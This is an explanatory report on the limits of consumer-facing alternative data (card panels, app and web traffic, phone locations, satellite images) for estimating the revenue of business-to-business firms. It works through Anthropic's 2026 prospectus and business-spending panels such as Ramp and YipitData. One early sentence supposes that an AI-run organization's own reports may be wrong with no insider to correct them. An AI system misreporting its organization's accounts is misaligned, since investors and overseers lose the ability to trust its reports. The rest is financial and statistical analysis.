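# Why consumer-facing alternative data reveals little about compute-intensive and business-to-business operations

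## What consumer-facing alternative data measures, and what it requires of a company

Alternative data is information about a company, such as card payments, app use or satellite images, that doesn't come from the company's own reports. Fund managers have bought it for more than a decade, often to learn how a business is doing before its quarterly results appear. *AI’s Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026) is a survey by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler of 107 people at hedge funds, private equity firms and venture capital firms. It found that 90 percent of them were using alternative data in late 2025, up from 67 percent in the 2024 survey. It also cites an estimate that the world market is worth more than $15 billion.

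The same records can serve to test what a company reports. If a clothing chain announces rising sales while shoppers' cards show falling ones, an investor or an investigator has grounds to ask why. Much of the data on sale suits this kind of test because it is consumer-facing, meaning that it records what individual shoppers, visitors or app users do. (Vendors also sell headcounts, job postings and records of companies' own spending, which work differently.)

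Outsiders would have particular reason to want such checks on an AI-run organization, meaning one where AI systems make most daily decisions, regardless of who legally owns it, because its own reports may be wrong and there may be no insider able to correct them.

### From a purchase to a revenue estimate

Card payments are the most direct of these records. A bank, payment processor or budgeting app removes the names from its customers' transactions and sells the rest: an anonymous card number, a date, an amount and a line of text that identifies the seller. A data firm then groups the lines of text by company, since one chain may appear under hundreds of store codes, and adds up what the cardholders spent at each company. The cardholders form a panel, a fixed group whose payments are used to represent everyone's.

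The step from panel to revenue is short. Suppose a chain reported $1,000 million for the third quarter of last year, when panel members spent $4.0 million there, and that they spent $4.4 million in the same quarter this year. The analyst computes:

estimated revenue = revenue reported a year ago × (panel spending now ÷ panel spending a year ago)

which gives $1,100 million. The sum goes wrong if the panel itself grew, because new members bring new spending that has nothing to do with the chain. Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix (2026), in *Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data*, meet the same problem in a much larger set of records. The three economists work at the Federal Reserve Board and use its supervisory data on consumer credit cards from 13 large banks, between 142 and 247 million cards a month. They take the average spending per card, counting only cards with purchases that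 month, and measure its growth over twelve months. A bank that signs up a million new customers therefore does not register as a consumer boom, though a change in the mix of active cards can still move the average.

Card data can track national spending closely. In their results, growth in card spending explained 92 percent of the variation in monthly growth of official consumer spending, excluding categories that cards cover poorly, and 71 percent of the variation in retail sales growth. These figures are for the whole country, though, and the series from individual banks could be noisy even when the total was accurate. An investor's panel, which may come from one bank or one app, has less data to average over.

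The calculation above also relies on revenue that the company itself reported, which is a bigger problem for an investigator than for a forecaster. If the chain has overstated its sales by a fifth every quarter, panel growth and reported growth will still agree, and only a change in the rate of overstatement will show up. For a private company that publishes no revenue, the analyst has to scale up the panel's sales based on its share of the population, or use a ratio from a similar chain that does report. Either way, the level of revenue is much less certain than whether it is rising or falling.

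Email receipt data comes from buyers. A firm offers a free tool that tracks parcels or tidies an inbox, and users give it access to their email. Software then finds the order confirmations and extracts the shop, items, prices and date. A card record shows only that someone paid a supermarket $80, while an itemized receipt shows which brands they bought. Email receipts cover online orders well but capture very few in-store purchases.

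App and web data track usage, which is one step removed from payment. Measurement firms recruit people who let software log which apps they open or which pages they visit. The firms combine these logs with app-store rankings and traffic counts that some developers share, then estimate downloads, active users, visits and time spent for the whole population. To estimate revenue, an analyst multiplies the number of active users by the share who pay and the average price. Only the number of active users comes from measurement. The share who pay and the average price usually come from the company's past disclosures or from a guess, and they can change without any change in traffic.

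Phone-location data works in a similar way for physical premises. Apps with permission to read a phone's position pass the coordinates to data firms. An analyst draws a boundary around each store, counts the phones that stay inside it for more than a few minutes, and scales up the count based on how many phones the panel has in the surrounding area. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) describes a study by Painter that used smartphone locations to follow visits to Walmart after the company publicly supported tighter gun control. Visits fell overall, though they rose in counties likely to agree with the company's position. The data doesn't show what visitors bought, so an analyst estimating revenue has to assume how many of them spent money and how much.

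Satellite images of store parking lots are cruder still. The payments news site PYMNTS lists them among the data that hedge funds mine with AI. An image company photographs the same lots repeatedly, software counts the cars, and an analyst compares the count with one from the same weekday and hour a year before. Clouds, the satellite's fixed passing time and lots shared with other businesses all add error. The count is useful mainly when it covers hundreds of stores, so that errors at individual stores average out.

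### A grocery chain and a seller of factory software

All of these methods depend on the company under study having certain features, which are easy to overlook because retailers have nearly all of them. A hypothetical grocery chain with two million customers could have the same revenue as a hypothetical firm that sells scheduling software to the operators of 60 factories.

Sampling works for the grocer because it has many small buyers. A panel that contains a random 1 percent of customers will include about 20,000 of the grocer's. If they all spent similar amounts, the sampling error would be around 0.7 percent. Unequal spending raises the error, but the estimate stays usable. A panel that leans towards the young or the well-off also has a bias that adding members will not fix. The software firm has only 60 customers, all factory operators, so a 1 percent panel would contain an average of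 0.6 of them. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. If it contains one, scaling up by a hundred gives an estimate of 100 customers. Statistical adjustments can't fix this, and the problem is worse in practice because one or two large accounts often supply a big part of such a firm's revenue.

The grocer's customers pay by card, but a factory operator receives an invoice and settles it weeks later by bank transfer, which consumer card data don't record. Card data also miss large household payments. Aladangady and colleagues excluded motor vehicles from their benchmark because people rarely pay for a car mainly by credit card, and they excluded housing too. A half-million-dollar software invoice is similarly unlikely to be paid by card.

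The payment record also has to name the seller. The Federal Reserve's card data contains only monthly totals per account, so it cannot produce an estimate for any single retailer. Commercial panels do name the shop, which is enough for a grocer. But a software firm may sell through a regional distributor or a cloud marketplace, which is a cloud provider's store where customers buy other companies' software and pay for it on the provider's bill. The payment then appears under the name of the distributor or the cloud provider. Some consumer companies have the same problem. Millions of people may buy a company's breakfast cereal, but their card statements show only the name of the store that sold it.

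Location and traffic data require a place or an app that people visit. The grocer has stores with parking lots, and probably an app for its loyalty scheme. The software firm has an office that its customers seldom enter and a website visited largely by engineers reading manuals and people looking for jobs. Its product runs inside the factories, where its main users are often other machines. When software uses a company's service directly through an API (an interface between programs), no one opens a web page, so the heaviest customer may generate the least web traffic.

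Last, the recorded activity must have a steady relationship to revenue. A grocer meets this requirement because it books a sale when the customer pays, and the average basket changes slowly. If the software firm sells a three-year subscription for $3.6 million and collects the whole sum in January, it will book $100,000 of revenue a month for 36 months. Payment data, if anyone could get it, would show $3.6 million in January and nothing for the rest of the term. Log-in data would show activity unrelated to the price, which may have been fixed years earlier.

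An empty result is therefore useful evidence about the grocer but not about the software firm. If the grocer claims two million customers and a large card panel contains no payments to it, something is badly wrong. If the panel contains no payments to the software firm, the firm's revenue could still be zero or $60 million.

A design tool that thousands of small studios buy by card on its website for $30 a month meets most of the conditions, even though its customers are businesses. Companies with both card and contract revenue are harder to assess, because an analyst can mistake partial data for the whole, whereas it is obvious that the method has failed when there is no data at all. If a tenth of a firm's revenue comes from card-paying individuals and the rest from contracts, a 40 percent rise in the card data accounts for four points of total growth. An analyst who assumes that the contracts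 grew at the same pace adds another 36 points without evidence.

### How far the market leans towards consumers

Lowenstein Sandler's surveys give a rough measure of which data funds use. In 2021, 64 percent of respondents named consumer transactions, which include credit card, debit card and personal account data. The figure was 52 percent in Lowenstein Sandler's *Alternative Data* (2022), still higher than for any other source. That edition calls consumer transactions respondents' "primary source", but respondents were asked only which sources they used and could name several. The percentages therefore include respondents who barely rely on this data.

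Later editions put the share at 54 percent in 2023, 61 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. These changes mean little because the mix of respondents also changed. Private equity firms made up 95 percent of respondents in Lowenstein Sandler's *Alternative Data Poised for More Growth in the Age of AI* (2025) and 39 percent in the next survey. But card data no longer led in the 2025 survey, where more respondents named social media (59 percent), web scraping (56 percent), cloud platforms (55 percent) and app use (47 percent). Fewer named geolocation (41 percent) and satellite imagery (35 percent).

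Some of those sources could describe a firm that sells to other firms, so the surveys do not prove that funds study only consumer businesses. The list of possible answers may be stronger evidence of a consumer focus, since none of the eleven categories in the 2025 chart, which range from biometric data to synthetic data, names payments between companies. Products for investors have also focused on consumer businesses. Euromoney's *How alternative data spread through finance* describes a dashboard that the analytics firm Exabel and the data vendor 1010data developed from card transactions and store visits at the start of the pandemic. The dashboard covered 11 subsectors, all within travel, general merchandise and grocery, and retail. When Bloomberg added alternative data to its terminals in 2023, it offered consumer transactions and location analytics, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Alternative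 Data is Now Mainstream; AI Could Be Next* (2024).

Academic work has the same restriction because of the data it uses. Conway and Boxell studied whether customers reward or punish companies for taking sides on divisive social questions. They used transactions from a payment card company that cover about 20 percent of US consumption, and assembled 116 such events, all at firms that appear in those transactions. For each event, they estimated what sales would have been without the stance, using the firm's own past sales and those of thousands of other firms. They found that after the most widely known stances, likely supporters spent 19 percent more at the firm in the following month and likely opponents spent 12 percent less. A maker of turbine parts that issued an equally controversial statement could not enter this kind of sample unless its customers paid by card. Aladangady and colleagues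 similarly narrowed the official consumption figures before testing card data against them. They subtracted six categories, so their 92 percent figure applies only to the remaining consumption: vehicles, housing and utilities, health care, financial services and insurance, other services, and spending by nonprofit institutions were all excluded.

### How much trade takes place between businesses

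National accounts give an idea of how much consumer records leave out. Gross output, the total of what industries sell, includes sales to consumers and other final users as well as sales between industries, according to *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts. Intermediate inputs are the energy, materials and services that industries buy and use up in production.

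The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026) puts the gross output of US private industries at $50.1 trillion, at an annual rate, for the second quarter of 2026. Its *Intermediate Inputs by Industry* (2026) puts their purchases of inputs at $21.0 trillion, or about 42 percent of gross output.

GDP excludes this trade so that the same output isn't counted twice. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, gross output is $4, but GDP is $3 because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour. This is the right way to measure what an economy produces, but it leaves out the miller's entire revenue, which someone verifying the miller's accounts would need to check.

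The 42 percent figure overstates domestic business-to-business sales because the St. Louis Fed's definition of inputs includes imported goods and services, but it also misses sales of capital goods. When one company sells another a machine, a server or a long-lived software license, the purchase counts as investment in the national accounts, which is part of final demand and stays in GDP. A supplier of data center equipment could therefore sell only to businesses and contribute almost nothing to the $21.0 trillion.

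The remaining 58 percent includes investment, exports and sales to government as well as consumer spending. Household and nonprofit consumption is about 68 percent of GDP, but that includes rents, new cars and the medical bills that insurers pay, none of which a card panel covers well.

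## Anthropic's accounts compared with what app, web and card trackers could see

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, runs a public chatbot but earns most of its money by selling other firms access to the same models. It was private until November 2026, so investors, rivals and journalists had to estimate its revenue from leaks, company announcements and web traffic data.

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. That version left several figures blank, but Anthropic filled in most of them, including its third-quarter results, in an amendment on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the price closed at about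 $97 on the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

A prospectus is a company's own report, although an outside auditor has to examine the annual accounts in it. It is still the best available benchmark for judging how much of Anthropic's business could have shown up in consumer-facing data.

### Who paid Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A month before the filing became public, Reuters obtained a confidential draft that broke down the 2025 figure. About $3.8 billion was consumption-based, meaning customers paid according to how much they used the models, and the other $789 million, or 17 percent, came from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

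That 17 percent is roughly the most that consumer trackers could have captured. The true maximum was probably lower, because employers buy subscriptions too. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by a research firm that follows private companies, lists Team plans at $20 to $125 per user per month and Enterprise plans that combine a per-seat fee with usage charges. If Anthropic counts those seats as subscriptions, part of the $789 million came from company budgets. A smaller error in the other direction comes from customers such as freelance programmers who pay for API use with personal cards. Their payments would appear in a card panel even though Anthropic counts the money as consumption.

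Two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on Reuters' account of the draft. Anthropic did not name the two customers. Each must have paid about $550 million, so together they brought in around $1.1 billion, more than all subscriptions combined.

Customers can also buy Claude through the cloud providers that host it, and in 2025 Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales this way. This share overlaps with the others, since a large customer may pay by consumption and do so through Amazon. The main proportions changed little in 2026, even though revenue grew enormously:

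| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $33.24 billion |
| Consumption-based | $3.8 billion (83%) | $26.3 billion (79%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion (17%) | $6.9 billion (21%) |
| Sold through cloud providers | 47% (Amazon and Google) | 48% (first half only; includes Microsoft) |
| Largest customers | Two at 12% each | None above 10%; top five about 25% |

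More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Sacra puts their combined spending at $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue for the period, and attributes the other 26 percent to about 40 million smaller customers. These smaller customers spent an average of about $230 each, close to the $240 a year that Claude Pro, an individual plan, costs when billed monthly.

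A random 1 percent panel of all these customers would include about 400,000 of the small ones, enough to accurately estimate the quarter of revenue that comes from them. It would include two or three of the roughly 250 customers that spent $10 million or more. The five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each between January and September, and there is a 95 percent chance that the panel would include none of them.

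### What each tracker would have recorded

Web measurement firms count visits to the chatbot's site, so they miss what customers' software sends to Claude through the API. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often runs in a terminal or code editor, so a programmer can use it all day without adding to the site's traffic.

The gap widens when the user is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software. Sacra points out that an agent may call the model many times while it reads code, edits files and runs tests, so a customer's spending can grow without a matching rise in users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had worked through 210 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, during a 21-hour search of biological data. The search was Anthropic's own research, but an outside customer paying list prices for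 the Opus 5.5 model would have owed between $840 and $4,200, depending on the mix of input and output. That equals 42 to 210 monthly payments for Claude Pro, and such a job might not involve any visits to the website.

App trackers can estimate purchases made through the app stores, but they would miss a subscription bought on the website. They also can't tell how much an employer pays for the people who open the app at work. A firm with the minimum 20 seats on the self-service Enterprise plan pays $4,800 a year for the seats, plus usage at API rates. It would need more than $95,000 of usage to count among Anthropic's $100,000 customers. An app tracker would record 20 users at most, whether the firm's annual bill was $5,000 or $500,000.

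Card panels come closest to measuring Anthropic's consumer revenue, because many individuals pay for Claude by card. If they subscribe inside a phone app, though, their card statement may name Apple or Google as the seller. The panels miss firms that pay by bank transfer, but records of company spending, such as those behind the Ramp AI Index, cover some of them.

Sales through cloud providers are even harder to trace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains that the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The bill may also cover storage and servers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it, according to 龙. Even someone who could read Anthropic's bank statements would therefore have seen much of this money come from two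 payers, and could not have identified the firms that had used the models.

Other companies build Claude into products that they sell under their own names. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software for lawyers, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. If Spellbook's customers kept using the same application and paying the same bill, a tracker that followed them would have recorded no change, even though Anthropic had lost revenue to OpenAI. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could make the same move at any time.

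Some data on API traffic is public. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, ranks models by the number of tokens it processes. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The ranking covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out direct and cloud sales. OpenRouter also warns that token counts do not translate directly into spending. Prices vary widely between models, and Anthropic's list price for a million output tokens is $10 on Sonnet 5.5 and $50 on Fable 5.1.

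### Ranking AI companies by audience and by revenue

Traffic figures gave a poor idea of Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), a Romanian news report, cites an estimate by the web measurement firm Similarweb that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had 2 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in May 2025. OpenAI expected revenue of more than $12 billion for that year, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). If revenue had been proportional to traffic, Anthropic would have earned about $240 million in 2025, but it booked 19 times that amount.

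Most of that error comes from business sales, and nobody at the time claimed the chatbot was Anthropic's main source of income. But subscription revenue alone was more than three times the $240 million estimate. The comparison is loose because the traffic figure describes a single point in the year, OpenAI's total included some business sales, and Anthropic's subscriptions probably included some seats that employers paid for. Still, it shows that two chatbots can earn very different amounts per visit.

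By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a larger audience than Anthropic but less revenue. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and Sacra describes OpenAI as having the largest direct consumer distribution in AI. Yet Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year at the end of July, while OpenAI's latest figure was $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Axios adds that the companies may not measure revenue the same way, but unless the accounting difference was very large, an investor who ranked them by audience would have got their revenue order wrong.

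### How far the trackers could show direction

Fund managers often care less about a company's size than about whether its growth is speeding up or slowing down, and consumer-facing data can help show that even when it covers a small part of sales. Anthropic's accounts partly support this view. Subscription revenue averaged about $66 million a month in 2025 and $767 million a month in the first nine months of 2026, nearly a twelvefold rise, while total monthly revenue rose almost tenfold. A tracker that measured subscriptions perfectly would have shown that the company was growing very fast, and would have overstated the pace only moderately.

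The same data could have exposed a false claim about consumers. Subscription revenue of $767 million a month is equivalent to about 38 million people paying $20 each. The real number of subscribers must be lower, since some plans cost $100 or $200, but would still be many millions. If large card panels in Anthropic's main markets had found almost nobody paying, an investigator would have had good reason to doubt the $6.9 billion. That test would not cover the other 79 percent of revenue, where a company could still report invented sales.

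Estimating Anthropic's total revenue from its subscription revenue requires a multiplier, which was 5.8 in 2025. An analyst who applied that multiplier to perfect subscription data for the first nine months of 2026 would have estimated total revenue of about $40 billion, 21 percent above the booked $33.2 billion. That error is tolerable for a company growing this fast. But the analyst could only have learned the multiplier from Anthropic's accounts, and Reuters published the breakdown only at the end of September 2026. Without it, plausible estimates varied widely. For 2025, an analyst who assumed that subscriptions made up half of sales would have estimated total revenue of $1.6 billion, while one who assumed 10 percent would have estimated $7.9 billion.

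The multiplier also changes, because the two parts of the business respond to different things. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52 percent. Outsiders can see a cut in Anthropic's price list, but they can't estimate its effect without knowing how much usage each price applied to. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, though it was written with only press reports of third-quarter revenue and a prospectus whose accounts stopped at the end of June.

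Prospective buyers had good reason to pay for alternative data, yet they still seem to have learned a good deal from Anthropic that they hadn't worked out from outside. In early October, they put a fair valuation at up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later in the month, according to The Paypers. Some of the change may reflect a general loss of enthusiasm for AI shares.

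### Why announced and leaked revenue figures did not fill the gap

While Anthropic was private, the most widely quoted measure of its size was its run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, explains that companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, almost twice the revenue it booked for that year.

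Both figures can be correct. A run rate of $9 billion implies revenue of about $750 million in December, but Anthropic had been much smaller in January. Its run rate was nearly $1 billion in December 2024, $2 billion around the end of March 2025 and $3 billion at the end of May, according to the unnamed sources behind the report that Silicon UK relays. An outsider who joined these points with straight lines, ending at $9 billion in December, would calculate:

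- January to March: an average rate of $1.5 billion for a quarter of a year, or $0.38 billion
- April and May: an average rate of $2.5 billion for a sixth of a year, or $0.42 billion
- June to December: an average rate of $6 billion for seven-twelfths of a year, or $3.5 billion

The total is about $4.3 billion, 6 percent below the booked figure. Run rates were therefore a much better guide to Anthropic's size than web traffic was, for anyone who collected enough of them.

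Leaks of actual quarterly revenue were more accurate still. In June 2026 the share-trading firm Augment assembled the public record into a mock prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1*. Augment put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion and warned that none of its figures were audited. In August, Fortune (2026) described investor documents that put it at $4.73 billion, which matches the filing. Press reports of $16.8 billion for the third quarter were within 1 percent of the figure Anthropic published on 2 November.

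But all these figures came from Anthropic, whether the company announced them or someone passed on its documents. Outsiders who trusted the company's bookkeeping could use them to learn what the books contained, but nobody could use them to check the bookkeeping, because an invented sale in June would have raised the run rate, the leaked quarterly figure and the published accounts alike. A card panel is less precise, but its data comes from the buyers. Outsiders had almost no data from buyers for the 79 to 83 percent of revenue that was consumption-based.

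Run rates are also a poor guide to later revenue. If Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July was one month's revenue multiplied by 12, the company took in about $5.4 billion that month. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so August and September would have averaged about $5.8 billion each, only 6 or 7 percent more than July. An investor who extended the run rate's rise from $47 billion in May would have expected considerably more.

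### The dispute over cloud sales

AI companies also record sales through cloud providers differently, which complicates comparisons between them. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). For some of its partner sales, OpenAI counts only the part it keeps. Reuters estimates that cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's cloud sales in 2025. At that rate, the sale would add $100 to revenue under Anthropic's gross method and $84 under a net method, with the same operating profit.

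The accounting treatment depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed by Axios, says this depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to June 2026 Reuters reporting that 龙 summarizes. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards.

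According to the filing, the fees came to about $351 million in 2025, so net accounting would have lowered that year's revenue by 8 percent, to roughly $4.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that increase alone would lower first-half revenue of $16.3 billion by about a sixth. OpenAI's "billions" was therefore an exaggeration if it meant the revenue Anthropic booked in 2025, but a fair description of the scale in 2026. Gross accounting may still have been correct, because a company that is the principal is supposed to record the full price.

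Anthropic's run rate would still be higher than OpenAI's after subtracting cloud providers' fees, contrary to the order that audience figures suggested. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, including those fees, or just under 20 percent of revenue. Even if all of that had gone to cloud providers, subtracting the same share from the $65 billion run rate would leave about $52 billion, still well above OpenAI's $40 billion.

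Anyone checking these sales from payment records would first have to settle the same accounting question. For the same $100 sale, the customer's records would show $100 paid to the cloud provider, and Anthropic's bank records would show $84 received. Neither record alone would establish how much revenue Anthropic should report.

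## Panels that record what businesses spend

Some data vendors build business-spending panels, which track companies instead of shoppers, using payment records from the companies' own books or from the firms that process their bills. These panels can include the bank transfers that consumer card panels miss.

7Park Data (2017), a New York vendor, launched an early panel of this kind called Business Spending Intelligence. It combined transactions from business credit cards with suppliers' invoices, and covered categories such as software, marketing, travel and food delivery. In its press release, 7Park called it the first product of its kind in the industry and said that data on business purchases had been extremely scarce until then. By 2026 investors and journalists could draw on much larger panels, including Ramp's and YipitData's.

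### Who is in the panels

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays suppliers' bills for its customers, so it has records of both kinds of payment. It uses them to publish the Ramp AI Index, a monthly estimate of how many US businesses pay for AI. The first edition, which Ramp (2025) described in a methodology note, covered more than 30,000 firms. By October 2026, Ramp was using data from more than 85,000. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product, which Ramp's software identifies from the seller's name and the individual lines on receipts and bills. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the firms were adopters.

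That is a share of Ramp's customers, who may be more likely than other American businesses to buy AI. Ramp concedes that this is "a fair criticism", but replies that the index also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which would make its figure too low. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that the customer base leans towards technology companies and leaves out large corporations that manage their spending through other providers, such as American Express.

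People who quote the figure sometimes leave out these caveats. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the St. Louis Fed, presents Ramp's result as the share of "all businesses". The Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of US firms, found that only 19.8 percent were using AI in the period ending 3 May 2026. Benaich warns in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that the two sources measure different things, so the gap does not prove either wrong. But the Census question covers free tools as well as paid ones, which should make its figure higher than Ramp's. The makeup of Ramp's customer base therefore probably explains much of the difference.

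YipitData gets its records from companies' accounting systems, which should contain a purchase no matter how the company paid for it. *Beyond Headcount Data*, a marketing article by YipitData product director Liu, puts the panel at more than 1,300 companies and about 250,000 software vendors. The firm's help pages give more detail about who is in the panel. *Mid-Market Panel Overview* describes more than 900 companies, 39 percent of them software businesses. YipitData says it deliberately weights this group towards software-driven, growing companies. *Enterprise Panel Overview* describes another 346 companies, which include about 15 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

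YipitData advertises on its website that it covers more than 250,000 private companies. These are the sellers named in the panel's books, and most of them can't appear often. Even if each of the 1,300 buyers paid 1,000 different software vendors, the average vendor would have only about five customers in the panel.

### How many firms pay, and how much

Ramp's most widely reported finding of 2026 was that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4 percent of Ramp's firms paid Anthropic in April and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. A month later Ramp changed its method to capture more of large firms' spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives the new shares and each one's change from the previous month, and subtracting the change gives the revised April shares.

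| Share of Ramp's firms paying, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January (old method) | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April (old method) | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April (new method, calculated) | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In the revised figures, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May. The new method added about seven percentage points to OpenAI's share and four to Anthropic's, enough to reverse their order for April.

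All these percentages are shares of firms, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out, and don't measure how much each firm spends. A studio with one $20 subscription counts as much as a bank that spends $2 million. A firm can also count toward both vendors' percentages. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), 16 percent of firms were paying both in January, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

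Spending is far more uneven. Among firms that paid for AI in September, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median within the top 1 percent was $9,568, about 600 times as much. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says no other software category Ramp tracks is as concentrated, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. One percent of Ramp's sample is about 850 firms, so estimates of total AI spending depend mostly on a few hundred buyers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* warns that this makes its figures for the top 1 percent volatile, and it revises them for all past periods.

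YipitData found less concentration, estimating that the top 1 percent of Anthropic's customers supplied 46 percent of its revenue in August, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a reposted news article. The difference may come partly from which firms are in each panel. Ramp has many small firms, and every hundred that join add one more big spender to the top 1 percent but little to total spending, so the top 1 percent's share rises.

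Ramp also publishes Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of token spending among a smaller group of customers, who use a Ramp product that imports their usage and bills from AI providers. Ramp says that this group is not representative of total AI spending on Ramp, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* adds that it leans further towards technology firms than the main index does. Anthropic's share of the group's token spending rose from 51.3 percent in the week ending 25 September to 60.5 percent four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2 to 35.1 percent. Total spending rose 8.9 percent between those weeks, so the group's weekly spending on Anthropic must have risen by about 28 percent and its spending on OpenAI must have fallen by about 14 percent.

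Yet Kharazian's monthly figures show token spending in October up by only 0.5 percent for Anthropic and 2.1 percent for OpenAI. The most likely explanation is that weekly figures are noisy, since one large project at one heavy user can move them. A fund that traded on the weekly shares would have been reacting to a large shift that barely appeared in the monthly totals.

### A Claude purchase on an Amazon bill

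Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud providers, and these sales are harder to find in a business-spending panel. Suppose a firm already rents servers from Amazon and starts to use Claude through the same account. Amazon's next bill is $180,000, with $120,000 for servers and storage and $60,000 for Claude. The bank transfer reads "Amazon Web Services, $180,000". The firm's bookkeeper may enter the whole sum as hosting costs, with Amazon as the supplier.

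An analyst who sorts payments by seller would conclude that this firm spends nothing on Anthropic. Ramp's software reads the lines of a bill, so it could find the $60,000 if the customer uploads the bill and Amazon lists Claude on it separately. Ramp's published method doesn't give the share of such purchases the software catches. Slash, which has its own data on business cards, has a similar problem with direct purchases. Its *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) compares AI vendors using only card payments, because descriptions on bank transfers, wires and checks identify the vendor much less reliably. YipitData seems to treat cloud purchases as a separate problem, since its *June 2026 Generative AI Market Report* (2026) lists use of AI models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google separately from enterprise spending.

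Missing these sales distorts growth rates because their share of revenue has changed. It rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026), so direct sales fell from 89 percent of revenue to 52 percent. If total revenue had grown a hundredfold over that time, an analyst with records of every direct payment would have measured only 58-fold growth. A customer that moved its Claude account from Anthropic's billing to Amazon's would also appear to have left.

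### The sampling error when a few customers dominate

The revenue of a company with a few large customers would be hard to estimate from a panel, even if the panel identified every payment correctly.

Suppose that each customer has the same probability p of being in the panel, independently of the others. The analyst adds up what the panel members paid and divides by p, so with a 1 percent panel the total is multiplied by 100. Averaged over all the panels that chance could produce, this gives the right answer. Any single panel may be far off, however, because a customer who pays x adds x/p to the estimate if it is in the panel and nothing if it isn't. The variance of that contribution is (x/p)² × p(1 − p), which simplifies to x² × (1 − p)/p. Adding up the variances for all customers, dividing by the square of total revenue and taking the square root gives:

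relative standard error = √( ((1 − p)/p) × Σw² )

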